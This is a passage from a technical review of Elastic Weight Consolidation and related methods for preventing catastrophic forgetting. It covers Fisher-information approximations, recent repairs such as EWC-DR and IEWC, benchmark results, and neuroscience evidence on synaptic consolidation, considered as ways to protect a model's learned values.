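Training, unlike random noise, moves many weights in a coordinated way, so interactions between weights can matter a lot. Suppose a network's old answers depend only on the sum of two weights, and the old loss rises by 5 times the square of any change in that sum. Each weight then has an importance of 10. If both weights rise by 1, the sum changes by 2 and the loss rises by 20, but the EWC penalty (with λ = 1) is only 10. If one weight rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the loss doesn't change, but the penalty is still 10. EWC therefore penalizes some harmful changes too little and also penalizes some harmless ones. The error grows with the number of weights. If the sum ran over 1,000 weights and they all rose by the same amount, the penalty would underestimate the damage by a factor of 1,000.

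In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) measured how much the diagonal leaves out by training a network small enough for them to compute its full Fisher matrix. The network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and learned two sets of handwritten digits in turn. On a scale where 1 means that two matrices have the same shape, the diagonal scored about 0.09 against the full matrix, and a uniform penalty scored about 0.01. The network still forgot less with EWC, which uses the diagonal, than with no protection. Replacing the diagonal with the full matrix reduced forgetting further.

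Even the full matrix failed when the network had to tell the digits of both tasks apart. Raising the score of a new digit lowers the scores of the old ones by an amount that varies from image to image. A penalty depends only on the values of the weights, so it can offset this effect only on average. De Haan and colleagues avoided the problem by applying a protective signal to the neurons' activity on each image before the weights change. Their method takes far more computation than ordinary training, and they say it does not yet scale well to large networks.

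The diagonal does even worse in diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, computed the full Fisher matrix of a small one and found that the diagonal had a relative error of nearly 1.0. A matrix of zeros would have an error of exactly 1. The reason is that when an image is mostly noise, almost every example pushes the weights along the same line. One direction therefore accounts for most of the matrix, which makes it approximately "rank-1". Their penalty stores the average gradient, μ, and penalises only movement along it:

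(λ/2) c (μ · (θ − θ*))²,

where c is a constant that sets the scale. This needs about as much storage as the diagonal.

Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on 1,000 classes of photographs, which the model learned in 20 groups of 50. They combined the penalty with distillation on images that the earlier model generated. They measured quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, and forgetting by how much each group's FID rose after the model had learned that group. Lower values are better for both.

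| Method | Final FID | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation alone | 69.0 | 46.2 |
| Distillation and diagonal EWC | 73.8 | 25.8 |
| Distillation and rank-1 EWC | 48.5 | 15.2 |

Wang and colleagues found that adding diagonal EWC to distillation worsened the final FID on all four of their datasets, while adding rank-1 EWC improved it. Without distillation, models trained with rank-1 EWC forgot more than those trained with diagonal EWC on every dataset. Wang and colleagues think the good regions for the old and new tasks barely overlapped without distillation. If so, even a more accurate penalty could not guide training to a solution that worked for both. Rank-1 EWC also relies on a single dominant direction that comes from the way diffusion models handle noise, so there is little reason to expect one in a language model.

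A more general compromise is the Kronecker-factored approximation, which keeps interactions between weights in the same layer. It represents them as the product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices hold two million numbers, about twice as many as the diagonal. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) reports that on digits with shuffled pixels, using this approximation rather than the diagonal mattered more than the choice between a single moving anchor and a separate anchor for each task. *Continual Learning with Quasi-Newton Methods* (2025) instead infers curvature from how the gradient changes as the weights move, and reports an average improvement of 8% over EWC.

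The Kronecker-factored approximation also works on language models. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a way to teach a finished model new material by training an earlier version of it and adding the resulting weight changes to the finished one. When the new material is very different from what the finished model was trained on, the method first removes the changes estimated to do the most damage. The diagonal version scores each change as the weight's Fisher information times the square of the change, the same quantity that EWC penalises. Removing 1% of the changes or fewer was enough to reduce interference with what the model had already learned. The Kronecker-factored version performed better and removed less, but the diagonal was still useful.

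### Five computations with one name

Kirkpatrick and colleagues released no official code and did not describe in detail how they computed the Fisher information. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five versions that programmers use:

- The exact version takes every old example, computes a squared gradient for every possible answer, and weights each by the probability the network gives that answer.
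- The exact version on a subset does the same for 500 randomly chosen examples.
- The sampled version draws one answer per example from the network's own predictions.
- The empirical version uses only the correct answer.
- The batched version also uses the correct answers, but combines the gradients of 128 examples before squaring.

The batched version probably became common because PyTorch, a popular programming library, makes it much easier to get a batch's combined gradient than each example's gradient. It is a crude shortcut because gradients can cancel. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, the average of their squares is 1, but the batched version squares their average and gets 0. Van de Ven found the batched version in two widely used continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, so it is probably the most common version in published research.

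Van de Ven tested all five versions on digits (Split MNIST) and small photographs (Split CIFAR-10), with each dataset divided into five tasks of two classes. The network had a separate output layer for each task. Each accuracy below is an average over 30 runs with the best λ for that version.

| Version | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Training time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12% | 84.91% | 972 s |
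| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93% | 84.57% | 668 s |
| Sampled | 99.12% | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 99.12% | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Batched | 99.11% | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No EWC | 85.41% | 69.53% | 627 s |

The digit task was too easy to show differences between the versions. On the photographs, the exact version scored 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points higher than the sampled, empirical and batched ones. Those gaps are only about twice the standard error of each average, and they are small compared with the 14 or 15 points that any version of EWC gained over not using it. The exact computation on 500 examples took no longer than the batched version and scored 1.2 points higher. Van de Ven therefore recommends saving time by using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula.

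The choice of λ matters more. On the digits, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. Averaging the gradients before squaring them may explain the difference. If the gradients of 128 examples are independent with a mean of zero, the square of their average is only 1/128 of their average square. A researcher who copies λ from a paper that used another version may apply almost no protection, or far too much. A report that EWC failed to preserve some behaviour means little unless its authors say how they computed the Fisher information and which values of λ they tried.

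### Importance fades as confidence grows

EWC usually measures importance at the end of training, when the network has learned most of its examples well and they therefore contribute little. Take the earlier yes-or-no classifier with an input of 1, and let p be the probability it gives to the right answer. The gradient of that answer's log-probability has size 1 − p, so the empirical Fisher information is (1 − p)². The true Fisher information, which the exact version computes, also counts the wrong answer. That answer has probability 1 − p and a squared gradient of p², which gives

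p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Raising p from 0.7 to 0.99 cuts the empirical Fisher information from 0.09 to 0.0001, a factor of 900. It cuts the true Fisher information from 0.21 to 0.0099, a factor of about 21.

Some reduction in estimated importance makes sense, because it takes a larger change to overturn a confident answer. At p = 0.99 the weight has to move by about 4.6 before p falls to 0.5, compared with 0.85 at p = 0.7. But the reduction is much too large. Moving the weight by 4.6 raises the loss by 0.68, while a penalty based on the true Fisher information predicts an increase of 0.10, and one based on the empirical version predicts 0.001.

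The sampled version is also unreliable when the network is confident. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the wrong answer supplies 99% of the true Fisher information but is drawn only about once in 100 samples. An estimate from 64 such examples would include no wrong answers about half the time.

Lim and See (2026) encountered vanishing importance in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*. Their network predicts how a battery's capacity will decline. When they measured the Fisher information after training had converged, it was close to zero for every weight, and the EWC penalty was only about 1/10,000 of the ordinary loss. They made the penalty active by measuring importance at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still substantial. This fix is questionable because it measures which weights mattered to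 a half-trained network. The results also did not show that EWC helps. Training with EWC on three batches of batteries in turn still gave errors 3.3 times as large as training on all of them together.

A larger λ could also have strengthened Lim and See's penalty. Raising λ can make up for a loss of importance that is equal across examples, but it can't correct the balance between them. Suppose an engineer measures importance on a language model's responses to harmful requests, and the model refuses flagrant requests with a probability of 0.99 and borderline ones with a probability of 0.7. If the responses are otherwise equally sensitive to the weights, each borderline request counts as much as 900 flagrant ones in the empirical Fisher information. EWC would then mainly protect the weights that affect borderline refusals, so a firmly learned value may get the least protection. This is an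 inference from the formula, since none of these experiments measured values.

Mislabelled examples can also dominate the importance estimates. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Davide Wiest trained a small two-class network on data in which 5% of the labels were wrong. The network fitted the mislabelled examples badly, so their gradients stayed large, and these examples supplied 78% of the total importance in the empirical Fisher matrix. If a few harmful answers in a safety dataset were labelled as correct, much of EWC's protection could go to the weights that most affect those examples.

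### Protection where none is needed

MAS avoids vanishing importance because it uses the size of the network's output instead of the loss. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Xuan Liu and Xiaobin Chang argue that it has the opposite fault, which they call redundant protection. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, or logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Under MAS, a weight that feeds an answer's logit has importance proportional to the logit's size, whether the logit is positive or negative.

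Suppose a network gives three answers logits of 5, 1 and −8. Their probabilities are about 98%, 2% and 0.0002%. MAS rates the weights that produce the third logit 1.6 times as important as those that produce the first, although raising the third logit from −8 to −7 would change the probabilities by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Holding those weights in place makes new tasks harder to learn while doing almost nothing to preserve performance on old ones.

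Liu and Chang found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They measured the importance of the final layer's weights using pictures from a single class. Only 33% of the importance that MAS assigned to the first five classes went to the correct one, compared with 56% for EWC, though EWC's scores were at most about a hundredth the size of MAS's.

It is less clear how much the fault affects performance. MAS did better than EWC in most of Liu and Chang's tests and about as well in Benzing's, but in one of Wiest's it did far worse, with 46.0% accuracy against EWC's 64.2%. For values, some of the protection may not be redundant. If the third answer is harmful, a designer may want to preserve its very low logit, since a long series of shifts of 1 would be harmful even though a single one would not.

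### Two repairs from 2026

Liu and Chang's fix, EWC-DR (for "done right"), reverses the sign of every logit while measuring importance. This turns a confident correct answer into a confident mistake, which produces a large gradient. In the yes-or-no example, the network's probability of 0.99 becomes 0.01, and the importance becomes (1 − 0.01)², or 0.98. A probability of 0.7 becomes 0.3, which gives an importance of 0.49. The firmly learned answer now counts twice as much as the uncertain one, instead of 1/900 as much. The network still uses the ordinary logits to make predictions and learn new tasks.

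Liu and Chang first trained networks on 40 to 100 classes and then added more in groups, without storing any old images. Each network had to choose among all the classes it had seen. The figures below are final accuracies, after the tenth added group.

| Dataset | EWC | MAS | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 11.5% | 29.1% | 44.9% |
| ImageNet-Subset | 5.8% | 13.7% | 58.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 7.0% | 15.3% | 31.4% |

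In another experiment, a model was trained on four tasks that combine images and text. After the last task, its accuracy at judging statements about pairs of photographs had fallen from about 73% to 52% with EWC, but only to 67% with EWC-DR. The model learned each new task equally well with either method.

These are large gains, though the comparison may overstate EWC-DR's advantage. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries that van de Ven found using the batched version. In a well-trained network, the gradients within a batch largely cancel, which would leave plain EWC with very little protection unless λ were much larger. Their pseudocode for EWC-DR also squares batched gradients, but reversing the logits keeps those gradients large. Liu and Chang do not present EWC-DR as the best available method, and several recent alternatives beat it in most of their tests.

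Liu and Chang analyse only the final layer, and the method applies only to networks that choose among distinct answers. It can also still protect weights redundantly. With logits of 5, 1 and −8, for example, reversing the signs gives the third answer nearly all the probability, and the weights behind it then get as much importance as those behind the first. Liu and Chang expect one answer to dominate like this only rarely. In their CIFAR-100 measurement, 62% of the importance in the first five classes went to the correct class, a somewhat higher share than under EWC.

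Wiest's repair, Improved EWC (IEWC), begins by asking what new training should leave unchanged. Wiest shows that EWC with the empirical Fisher information tries to keep the loss on each old example the same. If an example's loss gradient is tiny, small changes to the weights barely affect its loss, so it hardly counts. But later training can still make the network forget it. IEWC instead penalises how far the network's output moves away from the set of outputs that have the same loss. In practice, this means dividing each example's contribution by the size of its gradient at the output. The importance of weight i becomes the average over old examples of

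g_i² / (s + τ),

where g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, s is the squared size of the gradient at the output, and τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the yes-or-no example, g_i² and s are both (1 − p)², so without τ the importance is 1 at any level of confidence. Unlike EWC-DR, the method works with any differentiable loss, including those for forecasting and image generation.

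The constant τ brings back some of the original problem. Wiest sets it to 1% of the median value of s. If the median example has p = 0.7, then τ is 0.0009. An example with p = 0.99 then gets an importance of 0.1, about a tenth of the median example's, and one with p = 0.9999 gets about 0.00001. Examples the network has fitted perfectly get none. An engineer could reduce the effect by computing τ separately for the examples that represent values, so that the median reflects the model's confidence on those examples.

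Wiest compared IEWC with EWC on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 kinds of object. An image model learned them in ten groups of 20. Wiest chose λ on separate validation data and repeated the comparison with the classes in ten different orders. IEWC raised the final accuracy from 64.16% to 66.16%, a gain of 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Training without protection gave 28.1%, and training on all the classes together gave 82.0%. Both methods did best with the largest λ that Wiest allowed, so a stronger penalty might have improved either of them and changed the gap between them.

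IEWC also loses less accuracy than EWC and EWC-DR when labels are wrong. When a quarter of the CIFAR-100 labels were changed at random, EWC's accuracy fell from 56% to 28%, EWC-DR's from 59% to 46%, and IEWC's from 60% to 53%. In an exploratory comparison on ImageNet-R, EWC-DR scored 56.9%, below EWC's 59.8%, so the large advantage that Liu and Chang reported for EWC-DR doesn't hold everywhere.

On language tasks, neither IEWC nor EWC noticeably reduced forgetting. Wiest trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on three tasks in turn: judging the stance of Chinese texts, answering science questions and solving numerical problems. The final score was 56.9% with IEWC and 57.0% with EWC, a difference of −0.11 points with a confidence interval of −1.48 to 1.27. Training with no protection also scored 57.0%. Training on the three tasks together scored 63.9%, so there was forgetting to prevent.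 A variant of IEWC that gives unusual examples more weight had scored 62.7% against EWC's 59.7% in the exploratory comparison, but it scored only 56.5% in the stricter test.

Wiest concedes that reweighting the examples does not stop the average from hiding the importance of a weight that matters only for a small group of inputs, or keep the importance estimates from going out of date as the other weights change.

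## Does the brain protect learned valuations by stabilising particular synapses?

When Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed EWC, they cited mouse experiments suggesting that the brain keeps old skills by making the synapses that support them less plastic. If the brain protects values in the same way, that is some reason to expect EWC to protect them in an artificial agent. But most of the experiments concern movement, and the few on fear and reward suggest a more complicated mechanism than holding each synapse near its old strength.

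### Synapses that outlast the lesson

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions on the branches (dendrites) through which a neuron receives signals. Larger spines generally carry stronger synapses, and researchers can follow individual spines in a living mouse for months with a microscope. Yang, Pan and Gan (2009), in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, trained mice to stay on a rotating rod that gradually sped up. Over two days of practice, the mice formed more new spines than usual in the forelimb area of the motor cortex, and the extra spines equalled about 5–7% of all spines there. Mice that ran a similar distance on a slowly turning rod showed no such increase.

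More than 75% of the new spines disappeared within the next two weeks. The speed a mouse could manage correlated with the share of spines that formed in the first two days and were still there on day 7 (r = 0.93), but not with the total number of new spines accumulated by day 7 (r = −0.13).

The evidence for lifelong storage is weaker. Only 2 of 42 new spines in the motor cortex lasted three months, which is compatible with a true survival rate between about 0.6% and 16%. Yang and colleagues fitted curves to spine counts in a neighbouring area and estimated that 0.8% of new spines last 73–80 months on average. This is an extrapolation, because a mouse lives about 36 months.

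Two of their other results don't fit a simple account in which the brain protects learning by preserving synapses. Mice that lost more of their existing spines during training performed better (r = 0.94), so learning a skill seems to involve removing old connections as well as keeping new ones. Mice trained at one month of age still had the skill at four months, though they had lost about 30% of their early spines by then. A memory can apparently survive the loss of many synapses if enough of the circuit remains.

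In 2015, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues tested whether the surviving spines store the skill, which a correlation can't establish. They made a probe that attaches to spines that have recently grown or formed and shrinks them under blue light. UNC School of Medicine's *erasing memories of mice with a beam of light* reports that after mice had improved at a motor task, shining the light on the motor cortex reversed the improvement. The same treatment did not impair the skill when the probe had labelled spines from a different task. The labelled spines were concentrated in 10–20% of the neurons, with about 100 in each.

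*The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines in the Maintenance of Long-Term Memory* reports that shrinking the spines a day after training disrupted the skill. This is strong evidence that a newly learned skill depends on particular synapses, but it doesn't show that the brain keeps protecting those synapses against later learning.

Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan came closer to testing interference in 2015. They had mice run forwards and backwards on a treadmill and found that the two tasks triggered electrical spikes in different branches of the same neurons. Each spike strengthened the synapses active on its branch. When the researchers silenced a class of inhibitory neurons, both tasks triggered spikes in the same branches, and learning one task weakened synapses that the other had strengthened. This suggests the brain partly avoids interference by storing new learning in different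 places, which is closer to giving each task its own weights than to EWC. The finding is disputed, and *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons* notes that other groups recording in the motor and touch areas of the cortex mostly saw signals that spread through all the upper branches at once.

Spine lifetimes also differ between brain regions. Neuroscience News' *Synapses Last as Long as the Memories They Hold* reports that spines in the mouse hippocampus, which handles memories of events, last only weeks, about as long as the memories do.

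### Synapses with hidden states

Theorists have asked what a synapse would need in order to learn quickly and forget slowly. Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, begin with the simplest case, a synapse that is a switch between weak and strong. Suppose N synapses store a memory, events that could change a synapse arrive at a rate r, and each event flips the switch with probability q. After a time t, the trace of the memory is proportional to qN·e^(−qrt). Other changes create noise of about √N, so the trace sinks into the noise when

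t = ln(q√N)/(qr).

Because of the logarithm, this time is very short. With one event every five seconds and q = 1, a million synapses hold a memory for about 30 seconds, and a billion hold it for about a minute. Lowering q lengthens the lifetime, up to a maximum of √N/(er), where e is about 2.72. That is half an hour for a million synapses, but a new memory then starts only 2.7 times as strong as the noise. A uniformly low learning rate similarly weakens new learning in an artificial network.

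In the cascade model, a synapse is still either weak or strong, but each strength has a series of hidden states that differ in how easily the synapse can flip. An event that favours the other strength always flips a synapse in the top state, flips one in the next state half the time, one in the state after that a quarter of the time, and so on. An event that favours the synapse's current strength may push it one state deeper. A flip moves the synapse to the top state of the other strength.

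At any time some synapses are plastic and others are resistant, so the trace fades as t^(−3/4) instead of exponentially. Fusi and colleagues give an illustrative lifetime of 14 hours for a million synapses, but that figure leaves out the model's constants. Their fitted formula, with 15 states for each strength, gives about 70 minutes. The larger gain is in the strength of a new memory, which starts at about 160 times the noise. *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017) points out that lifetimes grow with N in the same way in a mixed population of simple switches, each with its own fixed q. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having a range of speeds, and doesn't require each synapse to track its own history.

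Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, replaced the discrete states with a chain of continuous variables. They compare it to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker, u₁, is the strength of the synapse. Learning pours liquid in or takes it out, and the levels then even out along the chain:

C_k·du_k/dt = g_(k−1)(u_(k−1) − u_k) + g_k(u_(k+1) − u_k),

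where C_k is the size of beaker k and g_k is the width of the tube to the next one. For the first beaker, the input from learning takes the place of the first term. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube half as wide, so each step along the chain is four times slower.

In this model the trace fades as 1/√t, which is about the slowest decay that keeps synaptic strengths bounded. The lifetime of a memory grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses, N, whereas in earlier models with bounded strengths it grew at best as √N. For the roughly 10¹⁴ synapses in a human brain, this difference would multiply capacity by almost ten million. Even a chain of only ten variables has a longest timescale of about two million memories, or four years at one memory a minute.

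Old learning is protected because the liquid flows both ways between the beakers. In one simulation, a synapse that had been strengthened five times and then weakened once stayed weakened. After 50 strengthenings, two weakenings had only a temporary effect, because the slower beakers refilled the first one.

EWC stores each weight's current value, anchor and importance. The models of synapses have rough counterparts to these, but the counterparts work differently.

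| | EWC | Cascade model | Benna–Fusi chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current strength | The weight | Weak or strong | First variable |
| Record of the old strength | Fixed anchor | None | Slower variables, which drift |
| Resistance to change | Importance | Depth in the cascade | Levels of the slower variables |
| What increases resistance | Effect on old predictions | Repeated events in the same direction | Repeated changes in the same direction |

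The last row matters most for values. In both biological models, a synapse becomes resistant to change when experience keeps pushing it in the same direction, whether or not the network's behaviour depends on that synapse. The models would therefore strongly protect a value that an agent practised daily, but give little protection to one that it learned once and needed in a rare emergency. Even a well-stored memory keeps fading unless something renews it. Under 1/√t decay, its strength falls to a tenth when its age increases a hundredfold.

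The calculations also assume that memories are random and unrelated, that synaptic strengthening and weakening are balanced, and that an ideal observer can read every synapse. Benna and Fusi found that performance drops drastically without that balance. Training a deep network breaks several of these assumptions. In *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, Zenke and Laborieux (2024) suggest that this may be why the cascade model has had limited success in deep networks. They also describe more successful adaptations, including reinforcement-learning agents with complex synapses.

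Fusi and colleagues model only everyday memories. They exclude learning under stressful or exceptionally rewarding conditions because special signals may protect it. Animals acquire many of their strongest valuations under those conditions.

### Learned fear

The best-studied learned valuation is fear. If a tone repeatedly comes just before an electric shock, a rat learns to fear the tone. This learning depends on the amygdala, a region deep in the brain. *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP* (Nabavi, Fox and colleagues, 2014) showed that changing the strength of synapses there can switch such a fear off and on.

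The researchers made the neurons that carry sound to the amygdala sensitive to light, then used pulses of light in place of a tone. Once paired with shocks, the pulses made 12 rats largely stop pressing a lever for a reward. The researchers then gave 900 pulses at one per second, a pattern that weakens synapses (long-term depression, or LTD). A day later the fear was gone. Five rapid bursts of light, a pattern that strengthens synapses (long-term potentiation, or LTP), brought it back. A second round of each had the same effects.

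The bursts caused no fear in rats that had never had the light paired with a shock, so they were restoring something the rats had learned, and some of that learning must have survived the weakening. In recordings from anaesthetised rats, the weakening pattern reduced the amygdala's response only modestly, to 82% of its original size on average. These results are direct evidence that a valuation can depend on the strength of particular synapses. They also show that those synapses were not locked, since 15 minutes of the right stimulation suppressed a fear that was days old.

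If the tone keeps coming without a shock, the rat gradually stops reacting to it, a process called extinction. Nabavi and colleagues found that the strengthening bursts that restored fear after LTD did not restore it after extinction, so extinction probably doesn't simply reverse the original strengthening. The fear often returns by itself, after a delay or in a new place. *Erasing fear memories* (Pizzorusso, 2009) calls such relapses a major clinical problem in treating trauma. In adults, extinction seems to leave the old valuation in place and add new learning that suppresses it, so an observer who judged the animal's values by its behaviour would conclude too early that the fear had gone.

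In young animals, unlike in adults, extinction can erase fears for good. Gogolla, Caroni and colleagues (2009) traced this change to perineuronal nets, a mesh of proteins and sugars that forms around some neurons as the animal matures. *Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure* reports that the nets in the amygdala formed at the age when fears became resistant to erasure. When the team dissolved the nets in adults with an enzyme, extinction could again erase fears.

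This is the closest known biological parallel to protecting a value, but the effect applied only to fears that the animals acquired after the enzyme treatment. The nets had to be there when the memory formed, so an experimenter can't remove a memory's protection by breaking them down later. They also surround whole neurons, mostly inhibitory ones, rather than singling out important synapses, according to Shi, Wei and colleagues (2019), who proposed that nets protect memories by limiting how strongly those neurons inhibit others. The engineering equivalent would be closer to changing the conditions under which a whole module learns than to adding a penalty on each weight.

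There is less evidence about learned liking. Researchers often study it with conditioned place preference, in which an animal comes to prefer a place where it received a reward. This training increases the density of spines in part of the amygdala. *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines in the Maintenance of Long-Term Memory* describes an experiment that disrupted actin, the protein that gives spines their shape, in the same region after the preference had formed. This impaired the memory, which suggests that learned liking also needs stable synapses.

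### What decides which memories last

Most changes to synapses fade within hours. Under the synaptic tagging and capture hypothesis, learning leaves a temporary tag on a synapse, and the change lasts only if the synapse then captures newly made proteins. Another event can trigger production of those proteins, so a significant experience may preserve memories formed around the same time.

Dopamine is one likely trigger. Many dopamine neurons fire when a reward is better than expected, so their activity resembles the error δ in temporal-difference learning. In 2009, Janine Rossato and colleagues tested dopamine's effect on lasting memory by teaching rats to avoid a place where they had received a shock. Twelve hours later, they blocked one family of dopamine receptors in the hippocampus. The rats still remembered two days after training but had largely forgotten by two weeks. Dopamine was therefore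 still affecting how long the memory would last twelve hours after the rats had learned it.

Dopamine signals a different kind of importance from the one EWC uses. It reaches many synapses at once and reflects how much an event mattered to the animal, while the Fisher information in EWC measures how much a weight matters to the network's predictions. A dopamine signal could protect a rare but serious lesson that the Fisher information, averaged over everyday inputs, would miss. It would also protect a mistaken lesson just as firmly if the reward signal was wrong.

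Consolidated memories can become unstable again when they are recalled. In 2000, Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux taught rats to fear a tone, played it again a day later, and immediately injected the amygdala with a drug that stops neurons from making proteins. The rats showed much less fear the next day. Without the reminder, the drug had no such effect. The procedure also worked two weeks after training, when the memory should have been stable. Neuroscientists use the term "reconsolidation" for the process of storing a memory again after recall. Attempts to use it to weaken fears in people have had mixed results.

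If the usual interpretation is right, recalling a memory briefly opens it to revision while other memories stay protected. In EWC, by contrast, how strongly each weight is protected stays fixed during training on a new task, whether or not the agent is using the old knowledge. Even online EWC weakens protection for all old tasks on a fixed schedule.

### Where the analogy fails

No known synapse computes a Fisher information. That would require information about how a small change in the synapse's strength would alter the probabilities of the whole network's answers, averaged over many past situations. A real synapse has access to the activity of the two neurons it joins and to chemical signals such as dopamine. SI is more local, since it needs only a weight's own gradient and movement, but how a synapse could obtain that gradient is an open question. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes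 spine stability in the hippocampus* acknowledges that what determines a spine's lifetime is only partly understood.

The brain also relies on replay. According to one influential account, the hippocampus learns new things quickly and then reactivates them, so that the cortex can gradually integrate them with older memories. The fact that animals can keep skills and fears for life is therefore not evidence that stabilising synapses alone would be enough.

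The two mechanisms may depend on each other. Zenke and Laborieux describe a 2015 simulation in which groups of neurons learned to respond to three stimuli and to stay active after each stimulus ended. Without consolidation, this activity gradually weakened the connections that brought in the stimuli. The groups remained but stopped responding to the stimuli, and eventually only one group stayed active, whatever the stimulus. Consolidation mattered more on the incoming connections than within the groups that held the memories. If the same is true of an artificial agent, protecting the weights that represent a value may not be enough, because the agent could still lose the ability to recognise when the value applies.

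## How well do the methods prevent forgetting on standard tests?

The first tests of EWC and SI, in 2017, used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. In one test, permuted MNIST, each task uses a different shuffling of the pixels. The shuffled images look like noise to a person, but a simple network can learn each version as easily as the original. With ordinary training, Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw accuracy on the first task fall as soon as the second began, and further with each later one. Earlier remedies, such as randomly switching off neurons during training, had given reasonable results on two shuffles at most. With EWC, the network learned a long series of shuffles with only a modest rise in errors. Zenke and colleagues got comparable results with SI. After ten shuffles, their network did only slightly worse than one trained on all ten together.

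Zenke and colleagues also introduced Split MNIST, which divides the digits into five tasks: telling 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on. After all five tasks, an unprotected network had fallen to chance on the first two, while a network with SI had lost little accuracy. Their network had a separate pair of outputs for each task, and much of SI's success turned out to come from the researchers selecting the right pair at test time.

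### Three versions of the same test

Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, showed how much the results depend on what the network is told. They distinguished three scenarios, which Split MNIST can illustrate:

- In task-incremental learning, the network knows which task it faces. Told that an image shows a 0 or a 1, it has to say which.
- In domain-incremental learning, it doesn't know the task, but the possible answers are always the same. It has to say whether a digit is even or odd, whichever pair the digit came from.
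- In class-incremental learning, it has to work out the task as well. Shown any digit, it has to name it.

They ran both tests in all three scenarios, with 20 runs of each method. For replay, they trained a second network to generate imitations of old images. One version labelled each imitation with the old network's most likely answer, and the other used distillation. The figures are average accuracies over all the tasks.

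| Method | Split, task | Split, domain | Split, class | Permuted, task | Permuted, domain | Permuted, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% | 81.8% | 78.5% | 17.3% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% | 94.7% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| SI | 99.1% | 65.4% | 20.0% | 94.8% | 95.3% | 29.3% |
| Replay | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 95.1% | 92.2% |
| Replay with distillation | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
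| All tasks together | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

EWC and SI worked about as well as replay when the network was told which task each image came from, but they did not prevent forgetting on Split MNIST when it had to choose among all ten digits. They scored about 20%, which is what a network gets if it recognises only the last two digits it learned.

The likely reason is that the network never saw a 0 and a 2 in the same task, so it never learned to tell them apart. A penalty on the weights can preserve only distinctions that the network has already learned. Replay trains the network on old and new digits together, so it can learn the missing distinctions. Even a crude form of replay helped a little. When van de Ven and Tolias used the old network to label the new task's images and trained on those labels too, they got 71.5% accuracy in the domain scenario of Split MNIST,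 more than with EWC or SI. The same method failed on permuted MNIST, where images from one task look nothing like images from another.

Deciding whether to refuse a request is closest to the domain scenario. The choice is always to comply or refuse, the requests keep changing, and they aren't labeled by the lesson they belong to. EWC's accuracy in that scenario was 64% on one test and 94% on the other, so the scenario alone doesn't determine whether EWC would work. Van de Ven and Tolias caution that MNIST images are easy to imitate, which makes generated replay look better than it is. This is less of a concern for language models, which can generate text like their training data.

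### Teaching Gemma2 Lithuanian

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Full-Parameter Continual Pre-Training of Gemma2*, applied EWC to a model many times larger, Google's language model Gemma2 2B. They used it on all of the model's weights, about two billion, while training it on Lithuanian web text. They then gave the model seven standard tests in both English and Lithuanian, covering school science, mathematics, reading, common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness.

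Without EWC, the model did worse on most of the tests than before the training. It lost much of its ability in school mathematics, probably because the web text contained so little mathematics. With EWC, it forgot less on all seven English tests, and values of λ between a thousand and a billion preserved this ability. It also beat the original model on all but two of the seven Lithuanian tests, reading comprehension and truthfulness.

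The penalty on change helped the model with the new language because a Lithuanian mathematics question requires mathematics as well as Lithuanian, and unprotected training had damaged the model's mathematics. Protecting old skills can therefore also improve new learning that builds on them.

Google has not released Gemma2's training data, so Šliogeris and colleagues measured the Fisher information on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. MMLU was also one of their seven tests, so the result on it is weak evidence. Results on the other six suggest that importances measured on one dataset can protect abilities that the dataset doesn't directly test. This is encouraging for protecting values, because an engineer will never have an example of every situation in which those values matter. However, they compared EWC only with no protection. A uniform penalty, a lower learning rate or replay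 might have done as well.

### Noisy and conflicting data

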